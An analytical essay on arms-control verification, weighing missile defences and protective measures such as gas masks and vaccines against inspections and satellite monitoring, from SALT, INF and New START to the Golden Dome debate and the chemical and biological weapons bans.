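Against 1,000 warheads, a defence that stops 99.9% lets one through, while a defence that stops 99% lets ten through. Inspectors could not tell these two defences apart by counting interceptors and radars.

Glaser's argument seems to contradict Jervis, who expected states to tolerate more cheating when defence has the advantage. In a war between armies, a few extra tanks usually make little difference against a strong defence. But the first few nuclear weapons to arrive do enormous harm, so a state may have a defence that costs far less than the attack and still worry about every small improvement in the other side's forces.

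The finding that a good defence allows a state to tolerate more hidden missiles is based on a fixed interception rate. A rival that wants to cheat can try to lower that rate with better decoys or by blinding the radars, and may gain more from this than from hiding missiles. It can do much of this work in laboratories, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought a ban on research would be extremely difficult to verify. The office also pointed out that the Soviet Union would have about as long to develop countermeasures as the United States had to develop the defence.

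The office was more hopeful than Glaser about the end state. It thought that an aggressor who managed to deliver a few weapons would still risk retaliation on a similar scale. That reasoning holds if both countries can get a few warheads through, but not if one has secretly found a way through the other's defence while its own remains intact. A government considering withdrawing its inspectors would worry about this second case.

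### What checking a defence has involved

During the ABM Treaty negotiations, the Soviet Union had thousands of air-defence missiles for shooting down bombers. American officials feared that it might upgrade them to intercept ballistic missiles, creating a nationwide missile defence under the name of air defence. The treaty therefore forbade both sides to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode".

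A missile's abilities are hard to judge from outside, so the Americans watched the tests. In 1973 and 1974 they noticed that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles. They raised the matter in the commission that the treaty had set up for such questions, and the activity stopped. A defence can sometimes be checked without inspectors, but in this case that required a treaty that restricted such tests and a commission where the Americans could object to them.

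The distinction became harder to maintain as governments built interceptors against shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit these "theatre" interceptors. In 1997 negotiators agreed on a technical line between them and strategic interceptors, but the agreement never came into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. *Incorporating Missile Defense in Strategic Arms Control* (2020), Thielmann's brief for the Deep Cuts group of American, Russian and German experts, reports that Trump ordered tests of American theatre interceptors against targets of intercontinental range, so that they could help defend the United States. In November 2020 one of them, an SM-3 fired from a destroyer, hit such a target. Russia and China now had the same reason to worry about American theatre defences that the United States had once had about the SA-5.

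The Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland raised a different doubt, about whether the launchers were only for defence. The sites are land versions of a naval missile defence system, and the United States said they were there to stop missiles from Iran. They use the Mk 41 launcher, from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said the sites could therefore fire cruise missiles at its territory, which would have breached the INF Treaty. American officials replied that the sites lacked the software and fire-control equipment to do so. This became harder to believe in August 2019, when the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land, just over two weeks after the INF Treaty ended. The Pentagon said the test launcher and Aegis Ashore were different systems.

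Early in 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choosing. The Spanish newspaper *El País* published the confidential offer on 2 February. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the two countries never reached an agreement on access. A visit could have shown Russia what the launchers held that day, but Russia would have needed more visits or continuous monitoring to know what they held a month later.

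Reagan's offer to let Soviet observers attend SDI tests had a similar limit. Observers might have learned whether a weapon could also hit targets on the ground, which was one Soviet fear, but they would not have learned how many the United States went on to build. Proving that a defence is harmless to others may also require a government to show them how to defeat it. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned, about proposals to give the Soviet Union SDI technology, that an adversary could study the plans for weaknesses and learn how to evade or destroy the defence. An observer with good instruments might learn some of the same things at a test.

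In a list published by Deep Cuts, Thielmann set out what a new treaty on defences might include. The parties would exchange plans for future interceptors and give notice of flight tests, including those of theatre interceptors. They would also have a quota of regular visits to test ranges, interceptor bases and radar sites, and rules for challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a breach. Thielmann proposed reviving the old limit of 100 strategic interceptors. Russia had 68 and the United States planned to have 64, so neither would have had to reduce its forces.

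Thielmann also wanted a single ceiling for offence and defence together, in which two interceptors would count as one warhead. With a ceiling of 1,000, a country with 50 interceptors could deploy 975 warheads, and one with 100 could deploy 950. Each government would have to choose between more interceptors and more warheads. Each would also have a reason to check the other's interceptors as carefully as its warheads, since a hidden interceptor would break the same limit.

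### Nitze's conditions and the negotiated transition

Supporters of SDI had answers to much of this. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Nitze set two conditions for deploying the new defences. The defences had to be able to survive an attack, and adding to them had to be cheaper than adding the weapons needed to beat them.

The survivability condition addresses the worst form of the first-strike problem. The Office of Technology Assessment described two defences in orbit, each vulnerable only to the other, so that whichever side fired first might disarm its opponent. The cost condition was meant to prevent an arms race. If an extra interceptor costs less than the extra missile it stops, a rival that keeps adding missiles will fall behind. Officials expected the Soviet leaders to see this and negotiate. If they refused, the officials argued, the United States would still gain, because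 for equal spending fewer Soviet missiles would get through each year.

Nitze's conditions would make a defence less dangerous, but they do little to remove the need for verification. If interceptors are cheap to add, they are also cheap to add in secret. Dispersing a system, moving it and supplying it with spare parts help it survive but also make it harder to count. The Soviet Union would also have had to believe the American cost figures. Its spokesmen had repeatedly said they would respond to SDI with more offensive weapons and countermeasures, and most observers seem to have expected this as the first reaction.

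Sharing the technology, as Reagan proposed, would answer the charge that the United States wanted superiority. But sharing could expose weaknesses, and the office also noted that many of the technologies had other military uses that the United States would not want to help the Soviet Union develop. In the hypothetical case, both countries had the same defence, and this did not make a first strike less attractive.

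The most persuasive reply is that the two governments would manage the change together. Nitze told an audience in London in March 1985 that the United States would negotiate over any deployment, although it would not give the Soviet Union a veto. With such an agreement, the defence would not have to be cheaper than the offence. According to the office, the governments could negotiate a favourable ratio by cutting missiles until the defences could cope with the rest. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* went further and argued that strategic defences might help arms negotiations. But a negotiated transition needs a treaty covering both offence and defence, which nobody had drafted, and a way to check both. Anyone who relies on this reply has therefore given up the premise that the defence needs no verification.

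The two sides also drew opposite lessons from the treaties of the time. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, *Time* magazine traced it to the ABM Treaty and concluded that governments can reduce offences only when they constrain defences. SDI's supporters had argued that the ABM Treaty did not significantly restrain the Soviets, and that the threat of SDI brought Moscow back to the talks. The timing favours *Time*'s reading, since Reagan did not conclude START while he was keeping every option for SDI open, and his successor did with the ABM Treaty still in force. However, the Cold War was also ending, which alone might have been enough to produce the agreement.

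### Golden Dome

The argument has returned with Trump's Golden Dome. In May 2025, Russia and China jointly called the plans "deeply destabilizing" and said they created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to considering nuclear arms control (Liang, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, 2025). New START's limits lapsed in February 2026. That May, days after Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", Xi and Vladimir Putin issued another joint statement. They said the project would have "serious negative consequences for international security", according to the text quoted in the South China Morning Post, and called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*, 2026).

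The first version of Golden Dome may be much smaller than the one condemned in these statements. The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would mostly join up existing systems to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second stage with new technologies would follow by 2035. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out Trump's whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty, though the two may not be describing the same system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon has refused the budget office's requests for briefings. Russian and Chinese planners can hardly be sure that the system will stay small if Congress's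 own analysts cannot find out what the Pentagon intends to build.

Rivals are likely to plan for the larger system in any case. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that they respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now. Putin presented the new Russian weapons he announced in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which were still small. Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control centre in Beijing, objects to this in particular, according to *Golden Dome for America*, a study of Chinese and Russian reactions by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In Jervis's terms, this capability removes what was left of the distinction between offence and defence, because a country planning a first strike would want a weapon that can destroy missiles on their launchers.

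CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* defends the system as an evolutionary step after decades of work under both parties, and notes that Russia and China have been building their own defences. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, calls the idea that missile defences are destabilising a relic of the Cold War. He points out that Russia and China expanded their nuclear forces while the United States went decades without modernising its own. This is a reasonable objection to blaming every new Russian or Chinese missile on American interceptors.

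Trachtenberg's argument does not support Reagan's claim, however. Reagan wanted a defence to make a sweeping disarmament treaty safe, whereas Trachtenberg wants one because he expects no treaty with Russia or China to serve American interests, so he does not need to explain how anyone would verify it. Golden Dome may even give the United States more to monitor. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* suggests that Congress might use intelligence briefings to follow how Russia and China change their forces and develop countermeasures in response, and consider whether to require reports on the two countries' cooperation in missile defence.

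In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has refused three-way talks since Trump's first term, well before Golden Dome, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia. Giving up Golden Dome would therefore not be enough to bring China into talks. But American defences also worry Beijing because its arsenal is small, and even a limited defence might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

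## When satellites and other national means are enough

A defence that itself needs inspectors cannot replace inspection, but governments can do without inspectors by observing from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972 and 1979 without providing for inspections of missile bases. They could do this because the negotiators chose to limit things that satellites could photograph.

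### How SALT made missiles countable

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers, with extensive inspections to check the freeze. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I) succeeded eight years later because satellites had improved. According to documents the paper cites, American officials had also had reservations about inspections, because they worried that Soviet visitors would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped the warheads get past missile defences.

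Satellites could reliably photograph a launcher but not the missile inside it, so American and Soviet negotiators limited launchers. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) forbade both sides to start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Either side could still put a better missile into an old silo if the silo's dimensions grew by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two delegations never agreed on what counted as heavy. They also left mobile launchers for later talks, and the Americans could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

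Both the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, relied on national technical means, such as satellites. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, intensive research had gone into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them with "deliberate concealment measures". These promises made satellites more useful, because if one side spread a new cover over a missile site, the other could object without knowing what was underneath. But the ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing building practices, so a shed that already hid work on submarines could stay.

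Satellite photographs could still mislead. In 1973 American analysts noticed new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile fields. The Soviet Union said they were shelters for launch crews, which, like missile silos, begin as deep holes, and the United States eventually accepted this. Years later, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos first among alleged violations.

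By the late 1970s, a single missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but radars and other sensors could track its test flights. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), therefore counted missiles by type. If a country had flight-tested a type with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. The treaty applied the same rule to launchers. It also counted every launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in the multiple-warhead category, because American analysts could not reliably tell the silos there apart.

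The treaty called for aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a certain job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of a type that also served as a heavy bomber, and it promised to alter them within six months so that they plainly could not carry out a bomber's mission.

These rules deliberately overcounted. Suppose a country has 100 missiles of a type it once tested with six warheads, but 40 of them carry only one warhead each. All 100 still count as multiple-warhead missiles. The country gives up part of its allowance for warheads it does not have, and in return nobody needs to look inside its missiles. SALT II never came into force, though both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

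### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty took a similar approach to radars. A large radar that warns of an attack can also help to guide interceptors, and a photograph cannot show which use its owner intends. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be built on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

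In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. It let American congressmen visit the unfinished building in 1987, and in 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. In *No Losers*, Perkovich counts the radar as a violation that the Soviet Union then corrected.

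The satellites found the radar years before it could have worked, which is the kind of warning Nitze wanted. Getting rid of it took much longer. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which instructed American delegates to the treaty's third five-year review, still listed Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar as an objective. The breach was clear because the treaty limited where a radar could stand, but photographs could not show why the Soviet Union had built it. Reagan believed it was part of a nationwide defence, while later Russian accounts describe an early-warning radar that planners put inland to save money.

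### When looking from outside is enough

Nitze's test can be written as a sum of delays. Let *b* be the time between the first visible sign of a violation and the moment the weapon is ready to use. Let *d* be the time the other side needs to notice the sign and be sure of it, and *r* the time it needs to respond. Looking from outside is enough if

d + r < b

If a silo takes 24 months to build, analysts need six months to be sure of what they are seeing, and a response takes a year, the side watching can complete its response six months before the silo is finished.

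A state can do without inspectors if the weapon is large, distinctive, slow to build and hard to move, and if a violation becomes visible before it matters. Size and a distinctive shape shorten *d*. Slow construction lengthens *b*, but only if it happens in view. A weapon that stays in one place is easier to count because analysts don't have to wonder whether they have counted it twice or missed it in transit.

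| Condition | Missile silo | Mobile missile | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Fits on a truck | Fits in a van |
| Distinctive | Mostly, with counting rules | Can resemble a permitted missile | Invisible inside the missile's nose |
| Slow to build | Yes, in the open | Yes, but inside a factory | A crew can add a stored one within days |
| Hard to move | Yes | No | No |
| Shows before it matters | Yes | Perhaps, in a flight test | No |

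The warships that the great powers limited in the 1920s and 1930s passed these tests as well as silos do. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could not detect slight excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think these mattered.

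A large object can be easy to detect but hard to distinguish from a weapon. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. Nobody could have hidden the shuttle, but the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. The two sides never agreed on a ban.

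A missile defence changes only *r* in the formula, reducing it almost to zero for any attack the defence can stop. If a rival builds a silo, this could remove the need for inspectors. It helps much less if the rival adds warheads inside existing missiles, because satellites may never find the added warheads.

### Missiles that could leave at night

The missiles that the INF Treaty abolished in 1987 did not meet several of these conditions. They were smaller than most of the missiles in the SALT agreements, and their launchers could move at night or under cover. The Soviet SS-20 also had the same first stage as the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the same factory made both. Satellite images could not show which of the two was leaving the factory in its canister.

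The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, and could in theory demand to see a breakfast cereal factory. The officials were more worried about exposing stealth technology and radar. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection altogether.

The two sides solved this by letting inspectors see only what they needed. American inspectors at the gate of the Soviet factory used an X-ray device to measure the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without opening the canister. The Soviet Union later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed. Soviet inspectors watched an American factory in return. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten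 a year for the last five.

Inspections ended in 2001, and the two countries then relied on national means. A total ban is easier to verify this way than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation and nobody has to count the rest. Even so, Russia developed and deployed a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, and the treaty ended in 2019 with the missile still in service. American intelligence had noticed the flight tests, but the missile resembled a permitted shorter-range one, and Russia denied that its range broke the treaty. Together, *d* and *r* were longer than *b*. The old inspections might not have prevented this, since they covered declared sites and existing missiles, not every factory in Russia.

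### Counting warheads

START I and New START limited warheads, the hardest item in the table to verify. START I still assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, but inspectors could now check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number. Each side could make up to ten of these inspections a year, plus 15 to check the other's data about its sites. Each side still monitored mobile missiles partly by satellite, and could ask the other to bring launchers out of their garages and display them in the open.

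New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a country no longer used up its allowance on warheads it did not have. But the other side could check the number only by inspecting the missile. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and eight at sites such as storage depots and test ranges. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts removed its nose cone. Covers hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them.

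Ten inspection visits a year can catch cheating that satellites would miss, because a silo looks the same from above however many warheads its missile carries. Suppose a country declares one warhead on each of its 400 missiles but secretly puts three on 40 of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles at random each year have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 40 in the first year, and about an 88% chance within two years. If the country cheats on half its missiles, the chance within a year is above 99%.

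The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was withdrawing its sites from inspection, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying most of the data the treaty required, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty expired in February 2026.

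The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and watch each other's bomber bases and submarine ports. Radars can follow test flights, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. But neither country still receives New START's twice-yearly declarations or notices of missile movements, and neither can inspect the other's missiles to count warheads. SALT II listed the American Minuteman III as a multiple-warhead missile, and the United States later reduced each one to a single warhead. Satellites cannot show whether American crews have put more back, or how many warheads Russian missiles carry.

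In January 2025, well before New START ended, the State Department told Congress that Russia might have slightly exceeded the treaty's warhead limit for parts of 2024, but that the department could not be sure. A small excess would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with well over a thousand deployed warheads each. The uncertainty will matter more if either side adds many warheads, which it could do without building new silos. New START's bans on concealment and on interfering with satellites have also lapsed, so each side has lost some of its legal protection for monitoring the other from outside its territory.

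### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Governments often refuse inspections that would show what satellites cannot. Coe and Vaynman built a model of bargaining between two states to explain why. In the model, one state might secretly arm, and the other wants to know whether it has. The first state can either open itself to inspection or stay closed, which leaves the other to rely on its own intelligence.

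A deal has to show enough to deter cheating. In slightly simplified notation, the would-be cheater keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the two states' combined savings from the deal, and so the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The secret work costs *k*, and *δ* discounts future gains slightly. The left side is the reward the cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

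An example with invented numbers shows how a missile defence could lower the detection probability needed in Coe and Vaynman's model, though they do not apply it to missile defence themselves. Let *δ* be 0.95, *λ* 0.1, *k* 0.2 and *G* 7, and let the deal save only the expected cost of arming, about 1.38. The other side then has to detect secret work with a probability of at least 28% in each period. If a defence makes the weapon less useful and reduces *G* to 4, a probability of about 4% is enough. Satellites too poor to support the deal without the defence might easily support it with the defence in place.

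This is another form of the double bind from the SALT debates, and it supports the claim that protection reduces the need for inspection. However, *G* falls less if the hidden weapon would still be useful against a neighbour the defence does not cover.

Inspection also has an upper limit in the model, because inspectors can learn things that would help in a war. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal. The host state expects this and refuses to let them in. An agreement with inspectors is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the host. In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, states need a substitute for inspectors mainly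 because inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most persuasive of Coe and Vaynman's cases. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's banned weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who examined it would have learned how he protected himself. He had reason to fear this, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, though he had none, and the United States invaded in 2003.

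Coe and Vaynman argue that the same trade-off often impeded arms control between the world wars and during the Cold War. They may give too little weight to domestic politics, which they regard largely as a consequence of the trade-off but other scholars have seen as the main obstacle. An American senator, for example, might oppose a treaty for reasons that no inspection scheme would address. Still, the model explains why the same governments accepted inspectors for some weapons and refused them for others, which a general dislike of the enemy cannot explain.

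### Technologies that are hard to watch

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked which technologies make this trade-off worst. They compiled a dataset of 24 technologies, from early firearms to drones, that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time and were counted more than once, which makes 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe rated each case on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, because outsiders need to see more when the uses look alike. They also rated how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspectors who come to see one thing will also see many others if the technology is widely used.

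| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

Agreements are easiest in the top left of the table. In the top right, states have tended to rely on national means or to restrict inspectors to certain places, because a visitor to a shipyard or an airfield can learn a great deal. Nuclear technology needs close inspection, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But governments have been able to accept inspectors because nuclear plants are few and separate from most other military activity. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right a "dead zone". The ban on biological weapons is the only agreement in their data that limits a technology there, and it has no inspectors.

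Their account of missiles differs slightly from Coe and Vaynman's. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. Satellites could verify SALT I partly because they had improved and partly because the missiles had become easier to recognise. This suggests that negotiators can also agree to make a weapon more recognisable, as they did with the Soviet tankers in SALT II.

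The dataset has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves and had to decide when a technology had moved from one category to another. Only two cases fall in the category where agreement should be easiest. The pattern is plausible, but it is better evidence of which difficulties negotiators will face than of whether they will fail.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be in use everywhere. This applies to AI systems and their code, but the data centres that train them are large buildings that satellites can photograph. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to limit what others do with such technologies than to limit the technologies themselves. But a violation would then become visible only after it had done harm. Protective measures would be more valuable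 under such an agreement, because every party would have to withstand the first violation.

### Whether a protected state can afford inspectors

Protection might also make inspection easier to accept. A state that is hard to attack has less to fear from what inspectors learn, so it could give them more access. This is an inference from Coe and Vaynman's model that they do not draw themselves. They name three things that should ease the trade-off: a neutral monitor, better remote sensing and more open societies.

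In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and other countries did not know this. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. Britain would have had much less to hide if it had been well armed.

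The Soviet Union's change of mind about inspections in the 1980s supports the same conclusion. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned the Politburo that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspections might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly affect the balance of power. They could accept the embarrassment partly because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, although its security came from the ability to retaliate rather than from defences against attack.

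A missile defence can also make inspection more dangerous for the country being inspected. Suppose that country has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack would normally destroy 60 of them. If the attacker has interceptors that can stop ten warheads, 30 of the remaining 40 would get through in reply. Now suppose inspectors learn enough about where the missiles hide for the attack to destroy 90. The ten surviving warheads would all arrive if the attacker had no defence, but the interceptors can stop all of them. The interceptors make the inspectors' information far more valuable to the attacker, so the inspected country has a stronger reason to keep inspectors out.

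In a treaty between equals, each country sends and receives inspectors, so its defences affect both sides' willingness to accept inspection. A country that shields its cities may be more willing to admit inspectors, but its rival will be more afraid of the inspectors it sends. Protecting its missiles instead, for instance with stronger silos, causes less of this problem. The protection also has to match the danger that inspection creates. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help someone overthrow him, so missile interceptors would not have made him more willing to open his palaces.

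## Gas masks, vaccines and the bans on chemical and biological weapons

Armies have carried gas masks through a century of bans on poison gas, while no government has yet relied on missile interceptors to make disarmament safe. But the countries in Reagan's gas mask comparison also kept their poison gas, which makes the comparison much less useful to his argument.

### Masks under the Geneva Protocol

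The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits using poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined on condition that they could retaliate with the same weapons, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The Protocol has no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a government could legally own a gas factory and a gas attack on an army leaves thousands of witnesses.

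Masks changed how armies used gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German chlorine hit unprotected troops and opened a gap of several kilometres in the French line. Once soldiers had masks, chemists looked for ways round them. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin as well as the lungs, and an arsenic compound meant to get through the filters and make soldiers tear their masks off. Masks saved many lives, but both sides were still firing large amounts of gas in 1918.

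In the Second World War, the European powers hardly used gas against each other on the battlefield, despite having large stocks. Britain had handed out about 38 million gas masks by the time the war began. Other cases help to show how much of this restraint was due to masks.

| Case | Did the target have masks? | Could it reply in kind? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1918 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
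| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Almost none | No | Yes |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Few | Hardly | Yes |
| European powers, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| United States against Japanese-held islands, 1944–45 | Some | Hardly | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Few at first | Hardly | Yes |

Italy, Japan and Iraq used gas against people who had few masks, but those people also had little or no gas of their own, so the lack of a strong threat of retaliation explains these cases as well as the lack of masks does. The Western Front shows that masks and the threat of retaliation together may not be enough to prevent gas use. In the Pacific, American planners considered using gas, but President Roosevelt did not allow it, probably more because of policy and public opinion than because of Japanese masks.

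The evidence that retaliation mattered is more direct. In May 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. Germany had tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not know about. Allied masks would have stopped much of the vapour, but tabun also kills through the skin, and Allied troops had no detectors or antidote ready for it. When Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told him that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but his answer made using tabun look much riskier.

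Gas also suited fixed trenches better than fast-moving armies, which would have had to cross the ground they had contaminated. In *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968), the historian Frederic Brown argued that armed forces had never made gas a normal part of their plans and so were seldom ready to use it. After the war, Hermann Göring is said to have told interrogators that Germany had no good mask for the horses that pulled much of its army's supplies. If he was right, this gap in Germany's protection helped to restrain it. Better masks would have made Germany safer from retaliation and therefore freer to attack, as a missile shield might.

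Masks probably contributed to the restraint by reducing what an attacker could gain, but it is hard to credit them with more than that.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in 1975, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. Its parties may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins except in types and quantities justified for peaceful or protective work. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers even undiscovered organisms. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

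The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought them slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. On this reasoning, a secret germ programme would not be a significant violation, so the lack of inspectors did not seem to matter much.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, to work alongside the military laboratories. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said after moving to the United States in 1992 that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation. Some of Alibek's claims remain unconfirmed,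 but the Americans who later helped to dismantle the plant found ten fermenters that held 20,000 litres each.

An accident and a defector exposed the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

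Western governments therefore took about fifteen years to learn what Biopreparat was. Stockpiling vaccines could not have revealed it sooner, because a stockpile gives no sign of what another country is growing. The Soviet Union did not see germ weapons as pointless because of Western medicine, but the protection available influenced which weapons it chose to make. Soviet scientists bred strains of plague that resisted antibiotics. They also worked on smallpox, and according to Alibek, the Soviet leadership saw an opportunity as countries stopped vaccinating against it.

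### Why a vaccine is not a gas mask

The charcoal in a mask's filter traps a wide range of gases, including some unknown to its designers. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise one organism or a few close relatives. In 1997 scientists at Obolensk, a former Biopreparat site, reported that they had added genes from a related bacterium to anthrax, and that the new strain killed hamsters immunised with a standard Russian vaccine. A country that had stocked only that vaccine might have had no useful protection against it.

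Suppose there are ten germs an enemy might use, and a country has vaccines against eight. If the enemy chooses at random, the vaccines will help eight times out of ten. But an enemy who knows which vaccines the country has will choose one of the other two. Vaccines are hard to keep secret, since governments license them and sign contracts with the companies that make them. To do better, the defender has to know which germs the enemy has made.

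Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States vaccinated about 150,000 of its troops against anthrax and about 8,000 against botulinum toxin. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with both, and had filled some with aflatoxin, a poison from mould for which there was no vaccine. Aflatoxin is a poor battlefield weapon, but the troops would have been in more danger if Iraq had chosen a more effective agent that the vaccines did not cover. UN inspectors established much of this after the war, which shows that inspection can uncover a germ programme, at least when a defeated country has to allow it. They found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

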